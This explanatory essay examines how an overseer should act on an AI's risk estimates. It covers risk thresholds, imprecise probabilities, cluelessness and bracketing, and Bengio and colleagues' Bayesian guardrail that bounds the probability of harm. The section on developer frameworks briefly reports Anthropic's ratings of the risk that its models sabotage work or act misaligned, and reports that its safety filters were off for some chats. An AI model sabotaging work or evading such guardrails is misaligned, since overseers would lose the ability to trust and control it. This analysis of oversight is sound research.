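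Such numbers rarely decide a case alone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has described its safety goals as general guides, not a basis for specific licensing decisions. In March 2026 the NRC announced Part 53, a new set of reactor licensing rules that relies more on calculated risk. Applicants propose their own risk measures and targets, as the law firm K&L Gates explains in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Breakthrough Institute complains in *Part 53* that the rules still have no single definition of "safe enough".

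A limit must also specify a period and the kinds of harm that count. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies' business cycle, but note that it would miss a biological weapon that took several years to develop. It would also miss everything the insect does after its first year. They mention that regulators might exclude indirect effects to keep the task manageable, but a plan's distant effects are mostly indirect. An overseer who adopted both rules could approve a plan almost regardless of the harm it would do after the first year.

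### What AI developers have adopted

Koessler and colleagues distinguish risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm, from capability thresholds, which specify what an AI must be able to do before its developer has to add safeguards. They recommend relying mainly on capability thresholds for now, because abilities are easier to test than risks. Ideally, a regulator would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how an ability, such as giving instructions for a biological weapon, could lead to deaths, and find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit.

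By 2026, developers had mostly adopted the capability half of this proposal. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits companies that sign it to specify criteria for acceptable risk from the most capable models and use those criteria to decide whether to proceed. The research center CSET notes that companies choose the acceptable level themselves, but must do so in advance so they can't relax it when a release is near.

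OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of some of these risks, but decides whether they are acceptable by sorting models into capability tiers and making a "holistic judgment". It may treat a model as having reached a new tier if it can't rule that out. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lets the company relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous system without similar protections, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This limit on added risk has the weakness that the two states' releases illustrated.

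Anthropic states its conclusions about risk in words. In February 2026 it called the risk that its models would sabotage important work "very low but not negligible". In August it raised its rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An overseer can't compare "low" with a threshold of 1%, or tell from the change in rating whether the risk has doubled or grown tenfold.

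The ratings also depend on judgments that outsiders may not share. Anthropic's February report rated the risk from automated research as very low. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the evaluation group METR, concludes that the report did not adequately support that rating.

Sometimes a basic fact in a report is wrong. The February report counted filters that block help with biological weapons among the company's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. A numerical estimate based on the same list of safeguards would have contained the same mistake.

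### Numerical limits with poor estimates

A limit set in advance is useful even when the estimates are poor. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide after the fact that whatever risk they found is acceptable, and that a limit makes this harder. A limit also lets an overseer treat different dangers consistently. Without a common scale, the overseer might accept no more than a 0.01% risk from insects but a 5% risk from a pesticide that would do the same damage.

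However, a strict limit gives whoever makes the estimate a reason to make it low. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, made a similar criticism of reactor risk studies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plant owners to calculate accident probabilities but set no minimum standards for the calculations, and the studies considered only damage to the reactor core, not to the pools of used fuel. An AI that does not lie would remove one source of such bias, but the people who choose its question could still leave out the pools.

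Very low limits may also require more precision than any analysis can provide. Suppose an AI calculates a risk of 0.001%, but its analysis has a 1% chance of containing a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 5%. The possibility of a mistake alone contributes 0.01 × 5% = 0.05%, fifty times the calculated figure. More detailed calculations within the same analysis won't bring the risk below 0.05%. To lower it further, the overseer would have to make a mistake less likely or less harmful, for example by releasing the insect on an island first.

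Koessler and colleagues conclude that, until estimates improve, risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them. Exceeding a limit might oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to carry out further tests. They also suggest dividing the estimate among several assessors. For a biological attack, separate people could judge how much an AI helps with the idea, with obtaining the agent, and with each later step. For the insect, one group could estimate the chance that it spreads, another the chance that it then attacks native beetles, and a third the chance that the beetles don't recover. Each group would find it harder to steer the overall probability toward a figure it wanted. Each has to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or the probability they get by multiplying their estimates may be far too low.

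It seems reasonable for an overseer to treat reported risks above its limit differently from those below it. If a company that wants approval still reports a risk of 3%, the true figure is unlikely to be much lower, so the overseer can refuse the plan. A report of 0.01% from the same company is weaker evidence of the true risk, and the overseer should also ask for safeguards that would work even if the estimate were wrong. When an honest AI can't settle on a single figure, the overseer needs a different rule.

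### Who decides how bad the harm is

An AI can estimate how many native species an insect will destroy, but that estimate doesn't determine how much farm income a species is worth. Someone has to choose *L*, and the choice greatly affects the approval threshold. With a benefit of 10, the threshold is 10% if the damage is valued at 90, 1% if it is valued at 990, and 0.1% if it is valued at 9,990.

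The acceptable probability of harm also depends on how much the overseer discounts future losses. At 3% a year, a loss of 990 in year thirty counts as about 408 today, which raises the threshold from 1% to 2.4%. Ecological evidence cannot show whether people alive in thirty years should count for less. If the AI built a discount rate into its report without saying so, the overseer would accept that judgment without knowing it.

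The company proposing the plan is a poor choice to set the acceptable probability of harm, because it receives much of the benefit while other people bear much of the harm. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. In 1986, after an inquiry into a proposed British reactor, Frank Layfield similarly concluded that public opinion should underlie the evaluation of risk. He recommended that the country's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. A draft of HSE's revised guidelines, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, drew over 150 responses.

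Some regulators try to infer an acceptable level of risk from the risks people already accept. Koessler and colleagues describe how shipping regulators took aviation's ratio of risk to benefit, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. The researchers doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue leaves out many benefits, such as scientific advances. Revenue would also leave out most of the insect's possible harm, because nobody pays for native beetles. A regulator can't consult future generations, so it would have to appoint someone to speak for them.

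Some decisions don't require people to agree on an exact value for the damage. If they agree that it lies between 90 and 9,990, a release with a 0.05% risk passes at every value in that range, and one with a 20% risk fails at every value. The overseer has to settle the disagreement only for risks between 0.1% and 10%.

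## What should an overseer do when the AI gives a range of probabilities, or none?

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described an urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains why no assignment of exact probabilities to the colors can justify both choices. The first choice makes sense only if red is more likely than blue. In the second, yellow wins either way, so the choice makes sense only if blue is more likely than red.

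Both choices make sense for someone who has a range of probabilities and prefers known odds. The chance of red is exactly 1/3, but the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3. In the second pair, the chance of "blue or yellow" is exactly 2/3, while the chance of "red or yellow" could be as low as 1/3. In 2009, the economists Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggested instead that people avoid unknown odds because whoever offers the bet might have rigged them. An overseer has some reason for the same suspicion if the company that would profit from a plan also supplied the evidence.

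Elga (2010) argues against ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but his example of a stranger with a bag is one of the clearest cases for them. The stranger pulls out a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54%, seems unfounded because the evidence is too thin, and a faster computer wouldn't help. The AI with two rival ecological models is in much the same position.

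### Rules for acting on a range

The range from those two models, 2% to 40%, causes no difficulty because all of it is above the insect's break-even probability of 1%. Suppose new evidence lowers the range to 0.2%–5%. The expected value of approving is 10 − 1000*p*, so it now ranges from +8 to −40, while refusing is worth 0.

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out the theory of a worst-case rule, which judges each option by its lowest expected value. Under this rule, approving scores −40 and refusing scores 0, so the overseer refuses.

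Under a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, the overseer chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is the most the overseer could lose by choosing it instead of the other. If the overseer approves and the risk is 5%, refusing would have been better by 40. If the overseer refuses and the risk is 0.2%, approving would have been better by 8. Refusing has the smaller maximum regret, so the overseer refuses under this rule too.

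The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted mix of the worst and best cases. With weight *w* on the worst case, approving is worth

−40*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 48*w*

which is above 0 only if *w* is below 1/6.

The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Approving is best below 1% and refusing is best above it, so the overseer may do either. Levi lets people narrow the choice further by their own values, such as a preference for security.

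In this example, each of the first three rules amounts to picking one probability from the range. The worst-case rule uses 5%, and the regret rule uses the midpoint, 2.6%. Hurwicz's rule uses a point that rises with *w* and reaches 1% at *w* = 1/6. The midpoint itself depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale it is exactly 1%, because 0.2% is as far below 1% as 5% is above it, and the overseer would be indifferent.

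The worst-case rule can also favor approval. Suppose the alternative is again the pesticide, and the AI estimates a 1% to 8% chance that the pesticide does equally bad damage. Refusing the insect then has a worst-case expected value of −0.08 × 990 = −79.2, compared with −40 for approving it, so the overseer approves.

The maximality rule is more permissive than Levi's rule. It excludes an option only if some single alternative beats it at every probability in the range. In *Maximal cluelessness*, Mogensen (2019) considers this rule at least as plausible as any rival. Suppose the overseer could also choose a small release, worth 2 if harmless and −298 if it does damage. At a risk of 0.2% it is worth 1.4, less than full approval, and at 5% it is worth −13, less than refusal. It isn't the best option at any risk in the range, so Levi's rule excludes it. But it beats refusal at 0.2% and full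 approval at 5%, so the maximality rule allows it. Mogensen objects to the worst-case rule on the grounds that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely doesn't require it.

When either permissive rule lets an overseer either approve or refuse, the overseer is undecided, which is different from thinking the two options equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But raising the insect's benefit from 10 to 11 doesn't decide between approval and refusal when the risk might be 0.2% or 5%.

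### Who sets the ends of the range?

The rules' verdicts can change when an end of the range moves slightly.

| Reported risk | Worst case | Smallest maximum regret | Hurwicz: approve if *w* is below | Levi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% to 0.9% | Approve | Approve | (always approve) | Approve |
| 0.2% to 1.5% | Refuse | Approve | 0.62 | Either |
| 0.2% to 5% | Refuse | Refuse | 0.17 | Either |
| 0% to 100% | Refuse | Refuse | 0.01 | Either |

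If the evidence can't determine whether the risk is 1% or 2%, it probably can't determine whether a range should end at 5% or 6%. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges therefore have the same arbitrariness they were meant to avoid. Carr proposes treating the problem as uncertainty about what to believe, which leads back to a kind of single probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that one could go on to use ranges of ranges, but argues that a model of belief needs only as much detail as its purpose requires.

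The worst-case rule is the most vulnerable to this problem because it depends entirely on the top of the range. A single far-fetched model that the AI declines to rule out can block a plan, even if the plan is safe under all the others. The overseer could ask which assumption produces the 5% and what evidence would rule it out. If the AI can assign weights to its rival theories, it can calculate the limits of the range more carefully.

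If an AI reports "0% to 100%" to avoid arbitrariness, ordinary evidence can never narrow that range. Suppose a cage trial gives a result that is 20 times as likely if the insect is harmless as if it is harmful. An AI that started with "1% to 99%" for "harmful" should move to about 0.05% to 83%. An AI that started with "0% to 100%" would still have the same range, because 0% and 100% don't change and the updated probabilities between them still fill the whole range.

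### Unwelcome tests and good plans refused

Free information never makes a decision worse on average when the overseer has a single probability, but it can when the overseer has a range. The following example adapts one that the philosopher Roger White gave about a painted coin. A supplier has two strains of insect, P and Q. One is harmful, but nobody knows which. The supplier tosses a fair coin to decide which strain to send, so the shipment has a 50% chance of being harmful. If releasing a harmless shipment is worth 30 and releasing a harmful one is worth −10, the expected value of release is 0.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 10 = 10, and the overseer approves.

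Now a laboratory offers to identify the strain for free. If it finds P, the chance that the shipment is harmful becomes the chance that P is the harmful strain, which is completely unknown. The estimate therefore changes from exactly 50% to a range of 0% to 100%, and the same happens if it finds Q. A worst-case overseer would refuse after either result, and would give up as much as 10 units to prevent the test. Mogensen reports that the worst-case rule can require people to accept a loss to avoid information, whereas the maximality rule only permits it.

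The overseer can avoid this problem by deciding before the test what to do after each result. A plan to release it whichever strain it is is worth 10 under every probability in the range, since the coin toss was fair. But the overseer then has to stick to the plan after seeing the result, even though the worst-case rule would then favor refusal.

Elga's argument against ranges relies on a similar inconsistency over time. Suppose an overseer reviews two plans in turn, and both depend on whether rainfall in the region will rise. Plan A loses 10 if it rises and gains 15 if it doesn't. Plan B gains 15 if it rises and loses 10 if it doesn't. The AI puts the chance of a rise between 10% and 80%. Across that range, A's expected value falls from +12.5 to −5, and B's rises from −7.5 to +10. An overseer who applies the worst-case rule to each plan separately will refuse both, and Levi's rule permits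 refusing both. Yet approving both would gain 5 whether or not rainfall rises.

Elga considers several ways out and rejects them all. The overseer could always act on the midpoint of the range, but if the evidence can't support an exact probability, it is strange for that evidence to determine an exact price for every bet. The overseer could also resolve to approve B after refusing A. Elga objects that B has the same consequences whether or not anyone ever proposed A, so the earlier refusal shouldn't matter to someone who cares only about consequences. He concludes that perfectly rational agents always assign a single probability to each claim, although two of them might assign different ones on the same evidence.

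Defenders of ranges have good replies. Sahlin and Weirich defend the worst-case rule in *Unsharp sharpness* (2014). Mogensen explains how an overseer who follows this rule can avoid the loss by reasoning backward from the second decision. If the overseer has approved A, adding B guarantees 5, while A alone might be worth −5, so the overseer will approve B. If the overseer has refused A, they will refuse B too and get 0. The first decision is therefore between 5 and 0, so the overseer approves A. Elga has since acknowledged that some rules for ranges exclude refusing both. Bradley and Steele also argue in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (2014) that people with ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

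Backward reasoning works only if the overseer knows that B is coming. An overseer who receives thousands of plans could at least group those that depend on the same unknown and judge each group as a whole. This seems better than inventing a precise chance of rain. BSPS's *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* adds that decision-makers with single probabilities and those with ranges generally behave alike once they have plenty of evidence, but evidence about effects in year thirty arrives after the decision.

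### When refusing could be a disaster too

Sometimes the AI can only list possible outcomes, without even a range of probabilities. Under the worst-case rule, the overseer then compares the worst outcomes directly, which are −990 for the insect plan and 0 for refusal.

Governments have adopted a similar attitude, called the precautionary principle. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions forbid an activity until its supporters show that it is safe. "Refuse whenever the AI cannot exclude disaster" is a strong version, and it is very demanding because an honest AI can hardly ever exclude a disaster within thirty years.

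The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong principle forbids refusal as well as action. If farmers will spray the new pesticide when the overseer refuses, and the AI can't rule out disaster from the pesticide either, the principle forbids both choices. Both have a worst outcome of −990, so the worst-case rule doesn't favor either. According to Sunstein, people think the principle gives clear advice only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They can easily picture the risk from a strange new insect but may not think of the harm from going without it.

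A defender of the precautionary principle could say that it applies only to new activities, not to inaction. That would restore a clear answer, but it would favor existing practices even when they are more dangerous. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner also defended a narrower version, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), by borrowing conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. An overseer should follow the worst-case rule when

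- nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- the overseer cares little about gains beyond what the safest option guarantees
- the other options could have outcomes that the overseer can't accept

Gardiner added that the outcomes under consideration must be realistic, so that a wild story can't block a plan.

The insect meets these conditions if the AI has no usable probabilities, farmers can manage without the insect, and the loss of native species would be unacceptable. The danger is realistic because close relatives of the insect have done lasting damage. If refusing would cause a famine, the second condition fails because the insect's benefits matter a great deal. If refusing means using the new pesticide, the rule has no safe choice to recommend, because no option guarantees an acceptable result.

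The weak point is the word "realistic". Deciding that one disaster is realistic and another isn't looks very much like judging their probabilities, which is impossible under the first condition. Still, an AI may be able to distinguish a danger with a known mechanism from a mere possibility, even if it can't estimate the probability of either. The overseer could replace "the AI cannot exclude disaster" with "the AI can describe how the disaster would happen, and refusing has no comparable danger". That change would allow many more plans, but the overseer would need to be able to compare the unknown effects of approving with those of refusing.

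### Do unknown effects fade or cancel out?

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that nobody can make such comparisons for the whole future. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that an act is right or wrong because of its consequences. Many ordinary acts affect who will be born, and those people's acts affect who is born after them, so anyone can foresee only a tiny part of the total consequences. Mogensen retells the story of Johann Kühberger, who reportedly rescued another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

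Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), points out that the problem affects non-consequentialists too, because any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight. One old reply is that the effects of an act die away like ripples on a pond. Greaves thinks this is wrong even for an act as small as helping someone across the road. The delay slightly changes other people's journeys, and a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives. Everything that child does is an effect of the act, and the number of people affected grows with each generation. For an overseer, the reply holds only where something ends the effects. Sterile insects die out, for example, but the farm income they save still changes people's lives.

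Another reply, that the good and bad effects cancel out, also fails for the actual results. Suppose an act has 10,000 independent effects, each worth +1 or −1 with equal probability. Their total will be about 80 away from zero on average, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. So the unforeseen effects of helping someone across the road will almost certainly outweigh the help itself.

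But long-run effects can cancel out in expected value, which decisions depend on. Helping the person could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but so could not helping. If the two outcomes are equally likely, they don't affect the difference in expected value between the choices. Greaves calls these cases "simple" cluelessness and considers them harmless.

This reply relies on a principle of indifference, which says to give possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know nothing about its color. The chance that it is red would be 1/2 if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if each color is a separate possibility. Greaves concludes that the principle needs limits and that mirror-image stories are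 safely within them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disputes this, arguing that simple cases can't be separated from harder ones in this way.

If Greaves is right, an overseer can ignore many of the disasters that an AI can't exclude. The AI can't rule out that releasing the insect would set off a chain of accidents that leads to a war in 2150, but it can't rule out the same war after a refusal either. An overseer who refused every plan that might end in disaster would be counting the first possibility and overlooking the second.

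### Reasons that pull in different directions

In "complex" cases, there are specific reasons to expect one choice to have much better long-run effects, different reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that distributes bed nets against malaria. Saving children's lives may make the population larger, or smaller if parents respond by having fewer children. There are also serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. It would be odd to call this fifty-fifty merely because the arguments are inconclusive.

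The insect could pose the same problem. Native bees may recover if it replaces pesticides, but farmers may clear more forest if it makes farming more profitable. An AI might understand both effects well over five years and have no idea which will matter more after a century.

Mogensen compares the bed-net charity, which at the time saved a young child's life for about $4,500, with one that spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The first seems obviously better, but if the long-run effects are large and their probabilities cover a wide enough range, some probabilities in that range will favor the second. Under the maximality rule, someone who cares only about doing the most good may then choose either charity. Mogensen can't prove that the range must be that wide, and is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but knows of no convincing decision theory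 that supports them without understating the uncertainty.

Very small probabilities are enough to cause this. Suppose a plan brings a sure benefit of 10 units, and the AI can't tell whether it raises or lowers the chance of a catastrophe worth −100 billion. If the plan could change that chance by up to one in a billion either way, its expected value could rise or fall by up to 100. Approving is then worth between −90 and +110 compared with refusing. An overseer who considers only the harm approval might do will refuse, and one who considers only the harm refusal might do will approve. Comparing the maximum regrets, 90 for approval and 110 for refusal, favors approval, but only because the possible increase and decrease in risk are exactly the same size, which leaves the sure benefit to decide.

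One objection is that the ranges aren't that wide. Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill argued in 2021 that, for some efforts to improve the far future, no reasonable set of probabilities would include one pessimistic enough to undermine the case for them. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton and colleagues consider this overconfident because such efforts can backfire. For example, research on new viruses might prevent a pandemic or help someone build a weapon.

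Greaves also notes that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh. Most people accept some arbitrariness in such choices and don't feel paralyzed, but that doesn't show that they choose well. An overseer who approves an irreversible release for other people needs a better justification than someone choosing a job.

### Outcomes missing from the list

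Ranges of probabilities leave out outcomes that nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that any expected value should account for these outcomes, and that people who want to do the most good for everyone can't compare their options once they try to account for them.

One could add a single entry, "anything else", to the AI's list. But Kollin and colleagues point out that there is no principled way to choose its probability. Its value is just as unclear. If "anything else" has a probability of up to 2% and could be worth anything from −10,000 to +10,000, it adds between −200 and +200 to the plan's expected value, so the known benefit of 10 hardly matters.

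*The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where people should stop trusting their best guess and start suspending judgment. It argues that in at least some situations, people understand a decision well enough to trust their guess. A forum post that links to *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* rejects DiGiovanni's argument because it depends on ranges of probabilities, which the post says Elga showed rational people don't have. The replies to Elga make this objection less convincing. Even if everyone should have a single probability, an AI can't give a separate probability to an outcome it has never thought of.

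Overseers of insect releases can learn something from past releases. If the surprises from those releases were mostly harmful, "anything else" should count against a new one, at least over the decades that the records cover. No such records cover centuries, but an overseer who refused every plan for that reason would still face the unlisted effects of refusing.

### Setting incomparable effects aside

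Kollin and colleagues propose bracketing, which means ignoring the effects you are clueless about and deciding based on the rest. In their example, donating to a bed-net charity is worth 10 to a child it saves, and donating to a wish-granting charity is worth 1 to a child whose wish it grants. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% with the wish and somewhere between 30% and 80% with the nets. The total expected value is 6 for the wish and between −60 and +15 for the nets, so the totals don't determine which is better. Setting future generations aside leaves 10 for the nets and 1 for the wish, so bracketing favors the nets.

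The simplest version removes each person or group for whom the better option is unclear. It can recommend an option that is certain to be worse. Suppose three people receive the following amounts, and the probability of rain could be anything from 0% to 100%:

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B gives a total of 20 in either case and option A only 11. But the better option for the second person depends on the weather, and so does the better option for the third. Removing both leaves only the first person, who prefers A. Kollin and colleagues therefore favor a second version, which looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear. Here it keeps all three people and chooses B.

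Even the better version can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. Someone who follows such rankings one step at a time could trade their way to something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having people compare whole plans in advance and exclude any that lead to such losses.

Bracketing doesn't settle whether to release the insect. With a risk between 0.2% and 5%, the release is clearly good for farmers, who gain 10, and clearly bad for native species, which lose between 2 and 50 on average. Bracketing lets the overseer set aside groups whose results are unclear, but here only the total is unclear.

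The result changes if the AI discovers that the insect might also help native species by replacing pesticides. Suppose the average effect on these species now lies between −50 and +5. The overseer no longer knows whether the release would help or harm them on average, so the overseer sets them aside and approves the release for the sake of the farmers. Alarmingly, a small chance of a benefit has removed a large possible harm from consideration. The answer also depends on how the overseer groups those affected, since treating each species separately might leave in the calculation some that would clearly be harmed.

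Another difficulty, raised by a reader of the forum post *Bracketing cluelessness*, is that some disasters people associate with the far future could happen soon and kill the people a charity is helping now. Those deaths are short-run effects, so ignoring future generations doesn't exclude them.

Bracketing is most useful to an overseer for effects that are not known to help or harm anyone, such as a release making some distant war more or less likely. If the overseer ignores those effects, a plan is no longer blocked just because the AI can't rule out every disaster. But there are specific reasons to expect a release to harm native beetles, and an overseer should be very reluctant to set that harm aside just because someone has found a possible benefit.

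## Can the AI's competing theories give a safe upper limit on harm?

A single far-fetched theory can set the upper end of a range such as "2% to 40%". An AI that has weighed its theories against the evidence can also report how plausible each one is. The overseer could then drop the least plausible theories and use the highest risk among the rest, but one of the dropped theories may be true.

### A committee with one right member

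*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a committee of wise people to introduce the problem. The members have different theories of the world that fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the members vote on whether an action is dangerous, the one who is right may be outnumbered. To be sure that the true probability of harm is below some limit, the committee has to use the highest probability any member gives.

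Some theories are more plausible than others, so the AI gives each one a prior weight before it sees any data. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation, then rescales the weights to sum to one.

Suppose the AI has three theories about what the imported insect will eat:

| The insect will eat | Weight | Risk of lasting damage | Weight as a share of the running total |
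|---|---|---|---|
| Only the pest | 0.90 | 0.1% | 0.90/0.90 = 1 |
| The pest and its close relatives | 0.08 | 0.8% | 0.08/0.98 ≈ 0.082 |
| Many native species | 0.02 | 40% | 0.02/1.00 = 0.02 |

The weighted average risk is 0.90 × 0.1% + 0.08 × 0.8% + 0.02 × 40%, or about 0.95%. A guardrail blocks any action whose estimated risk is above a set limit, so a 1% limit would allow the release. If the weights are right, allowing it is reasonable, but only barely. But if the insect does eat many native species, the overseer has approved a plan with a 40% risk.

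### Which theories count

Bengio and colleagues sort the theories from most to least plausible and keep the theory in place *n* if

*wₙ* ≥ α(*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *wₙ*)

Here *wₙ* is the theory's weight and α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. A theory belongs to the "cautious set" if its weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and every more plausible theory. The guardrail uses the highest risk that any theory in the set gives.

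The last column of the table shows which theories qualify. With α = 0.05, the many-species theory does not qualify, and the highest risk among the remaining theories is 0.8%. This is below the 1% limit, so the guardrail allows the release. With α = 0.01, all three theories qualify, the highest risk is 40%, and the guardrail blocks the release.

With α = 0.05, the guardrail is less cautious than the plain average of 0.95%, because the average gives the many-species theory a little influence, while the guardrail excludes any theory outside the cautious set.

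### Why the true theory rarely drops out

The main theorem sets out how small α must be. Let *w*\* be the prior weight of the true theory. If

α < δ*w*\*

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm is never higher than the highest one in the cautious set. "Never" covers every moment and every action the AI considers.

The proof tracks the true theory's weight as data come in. Unlucky data can make a true theory look implausible, but are unlikely to make it look extremely implausible. If the theory correctly describes how the data arise, 1 divided by its weight doesn't rise on average from one observation to the next. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that the price ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ, because otherwise an investor could buy the stock, wait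 for that rise and profit on average.

So the chance that the true theory's weight ever falls below δ*w*\* is at most δ. For example, if the weight starts at 20%, the chance that it ever falls below 1% is at most 5%. While its weight is above α, the true theory must be in the set, because the running total is never more than 1. The highest risk estimate from the theories in the set is then at least as high as the true risk.

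The observations don't have to be independent, which matters because an AI's actions affect what it sees next. If the three insect theories started with equal weights, α = 0.01 would give a guarantee of about 97%, and α = 0.05 only about 85%.

A simpler rule applies when observations are independent and come from a source that never changes. The AI multiplies each theory's weight by its risk and uses the risk from the theory with the largest product. For the insect, the many-species theory has the largest product, so the rule gives 40%. With enough data, the true theory has more weight than any other, so another theory can have a larger product only if its risk is higher than the true theory's. But the proof doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover ecosystems, because they change.

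### How small α has to be

Nobody knows the true theory's prior weight, since nobody knows which theory is true. If it is one in a million, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.05 × 0.000001, or one in 20 million. Any theory with more than that share of the total weight could then block the release.

A theory after the first qualifies only if adding it multiplies the running total of the weights by at least 1/(1 − α), which limits the size of the set. If the leading theory has 90% of the weight, the set can contain at most 11 theories when α is 0.01, but about two million when α is one in 20 million. Searching two million theories for the highest risk would take a lot of computation, and Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is much harder than approximating the weights.

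A starting weight of one in a million may also be far too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio and colleagues, suggests a prior that strongly favors theories with short descriptions. If each extra bit halves a theory's weight, a 20-bit theory starts at about one in a million and a 1,000-bit theory at about 10⁻³⁰¹. A full theory of an ecosystem would surely take more than 1,000 bits. The 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues therefore lists deriving limits from partial theories as an open problem. An example of a partial theory is the story people tell themselves about what could go wrong before they take a risk.

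Good evidence can shrink the set of theories quickly, because the effects of independent results multiply. Suppose a test gives a result that is 20 times as likely under the two safer insect theories as under the many-species theory. That one result would remove the many-species theory from the set at α = 0.01. Even with α at one in 20 million, five independent results like it would be enough. But the tests have to distinguish the theories, which is difficult when their predictions differ only about the distant future.

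### Slot machines that explode

Bengio and colleagues tried these guardrails in a small simulation of a bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. In each episode, an agent could choose among 10 actions up to 25 times. Each action had a visible pattern of ten zeros and ones, and its average payout depended on how well that pattern matched a hidden one. The agent learned about the hidden pattern from its payouts.

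If a payout went above a certain level, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set this level near the average payout of the best action in a typical episode, so the most profitable actions were also the most dangerous. They wanted to imitate cases where a user's goal, such as profit, conflicts with safety.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with different limits on the estimated risk of an explosion:

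| Risk the guardrail used | What happened |
|---|---|
| The true risk, which no real guardrail would know | Almost no explosions with strict limits, but many with a 10% limit |
| The weighted average | No explosions with strict limits and frequent ones with loose limits; generally less reward than with the true risk |
| The highest in the cautious set | With α near 1, few blocked actions and frequent explosions; with α near 0, few explosions but little reward |
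| The risk from the theory with the largest product of weight and risk | Similar to the cautious set with a low α |

A 10% limit is dangerous even for a guardrail that knows the true risk, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each have about a 93% chance of causing an explosion between them. Allowing more risk raised the agent's reward until, with the 10% limit and a high α, explosions ended so many episodes early that the reward began to fall.

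For mid-range values of α, the cautious set performed much like the weighted average. In some cases it had more explosions and less reward, and in others the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious set is better. There were 1,024 possible hidden patterns, all equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The theorem guarantees nothing when α is above about 0.001, and at values low enough for any guarantee, the guardrail blocked almost everything.

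The researchers also found that, for larger values of α, the highest risk in the set was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. It did well overall because it overestimated the risk of safer actions. An overseer who tests a guardrail should therefore check its record on dangerous plans separately.

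### True, False or Unknown

Bengio's *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* argued that people can't risk having a superintelligent AI that is confidently wrong about catastrophic harm. Bengio and colleagues address this problem in their 2026 paper on a design they call Scientist AI. The design centers on a predictor that learns from a fixed dataset and isn't rewarded for what happens after it answers.

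The training data keep claims separate from facts, to stop the AI from simply repeating what people say. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record that the company said this on a certain date, and the predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

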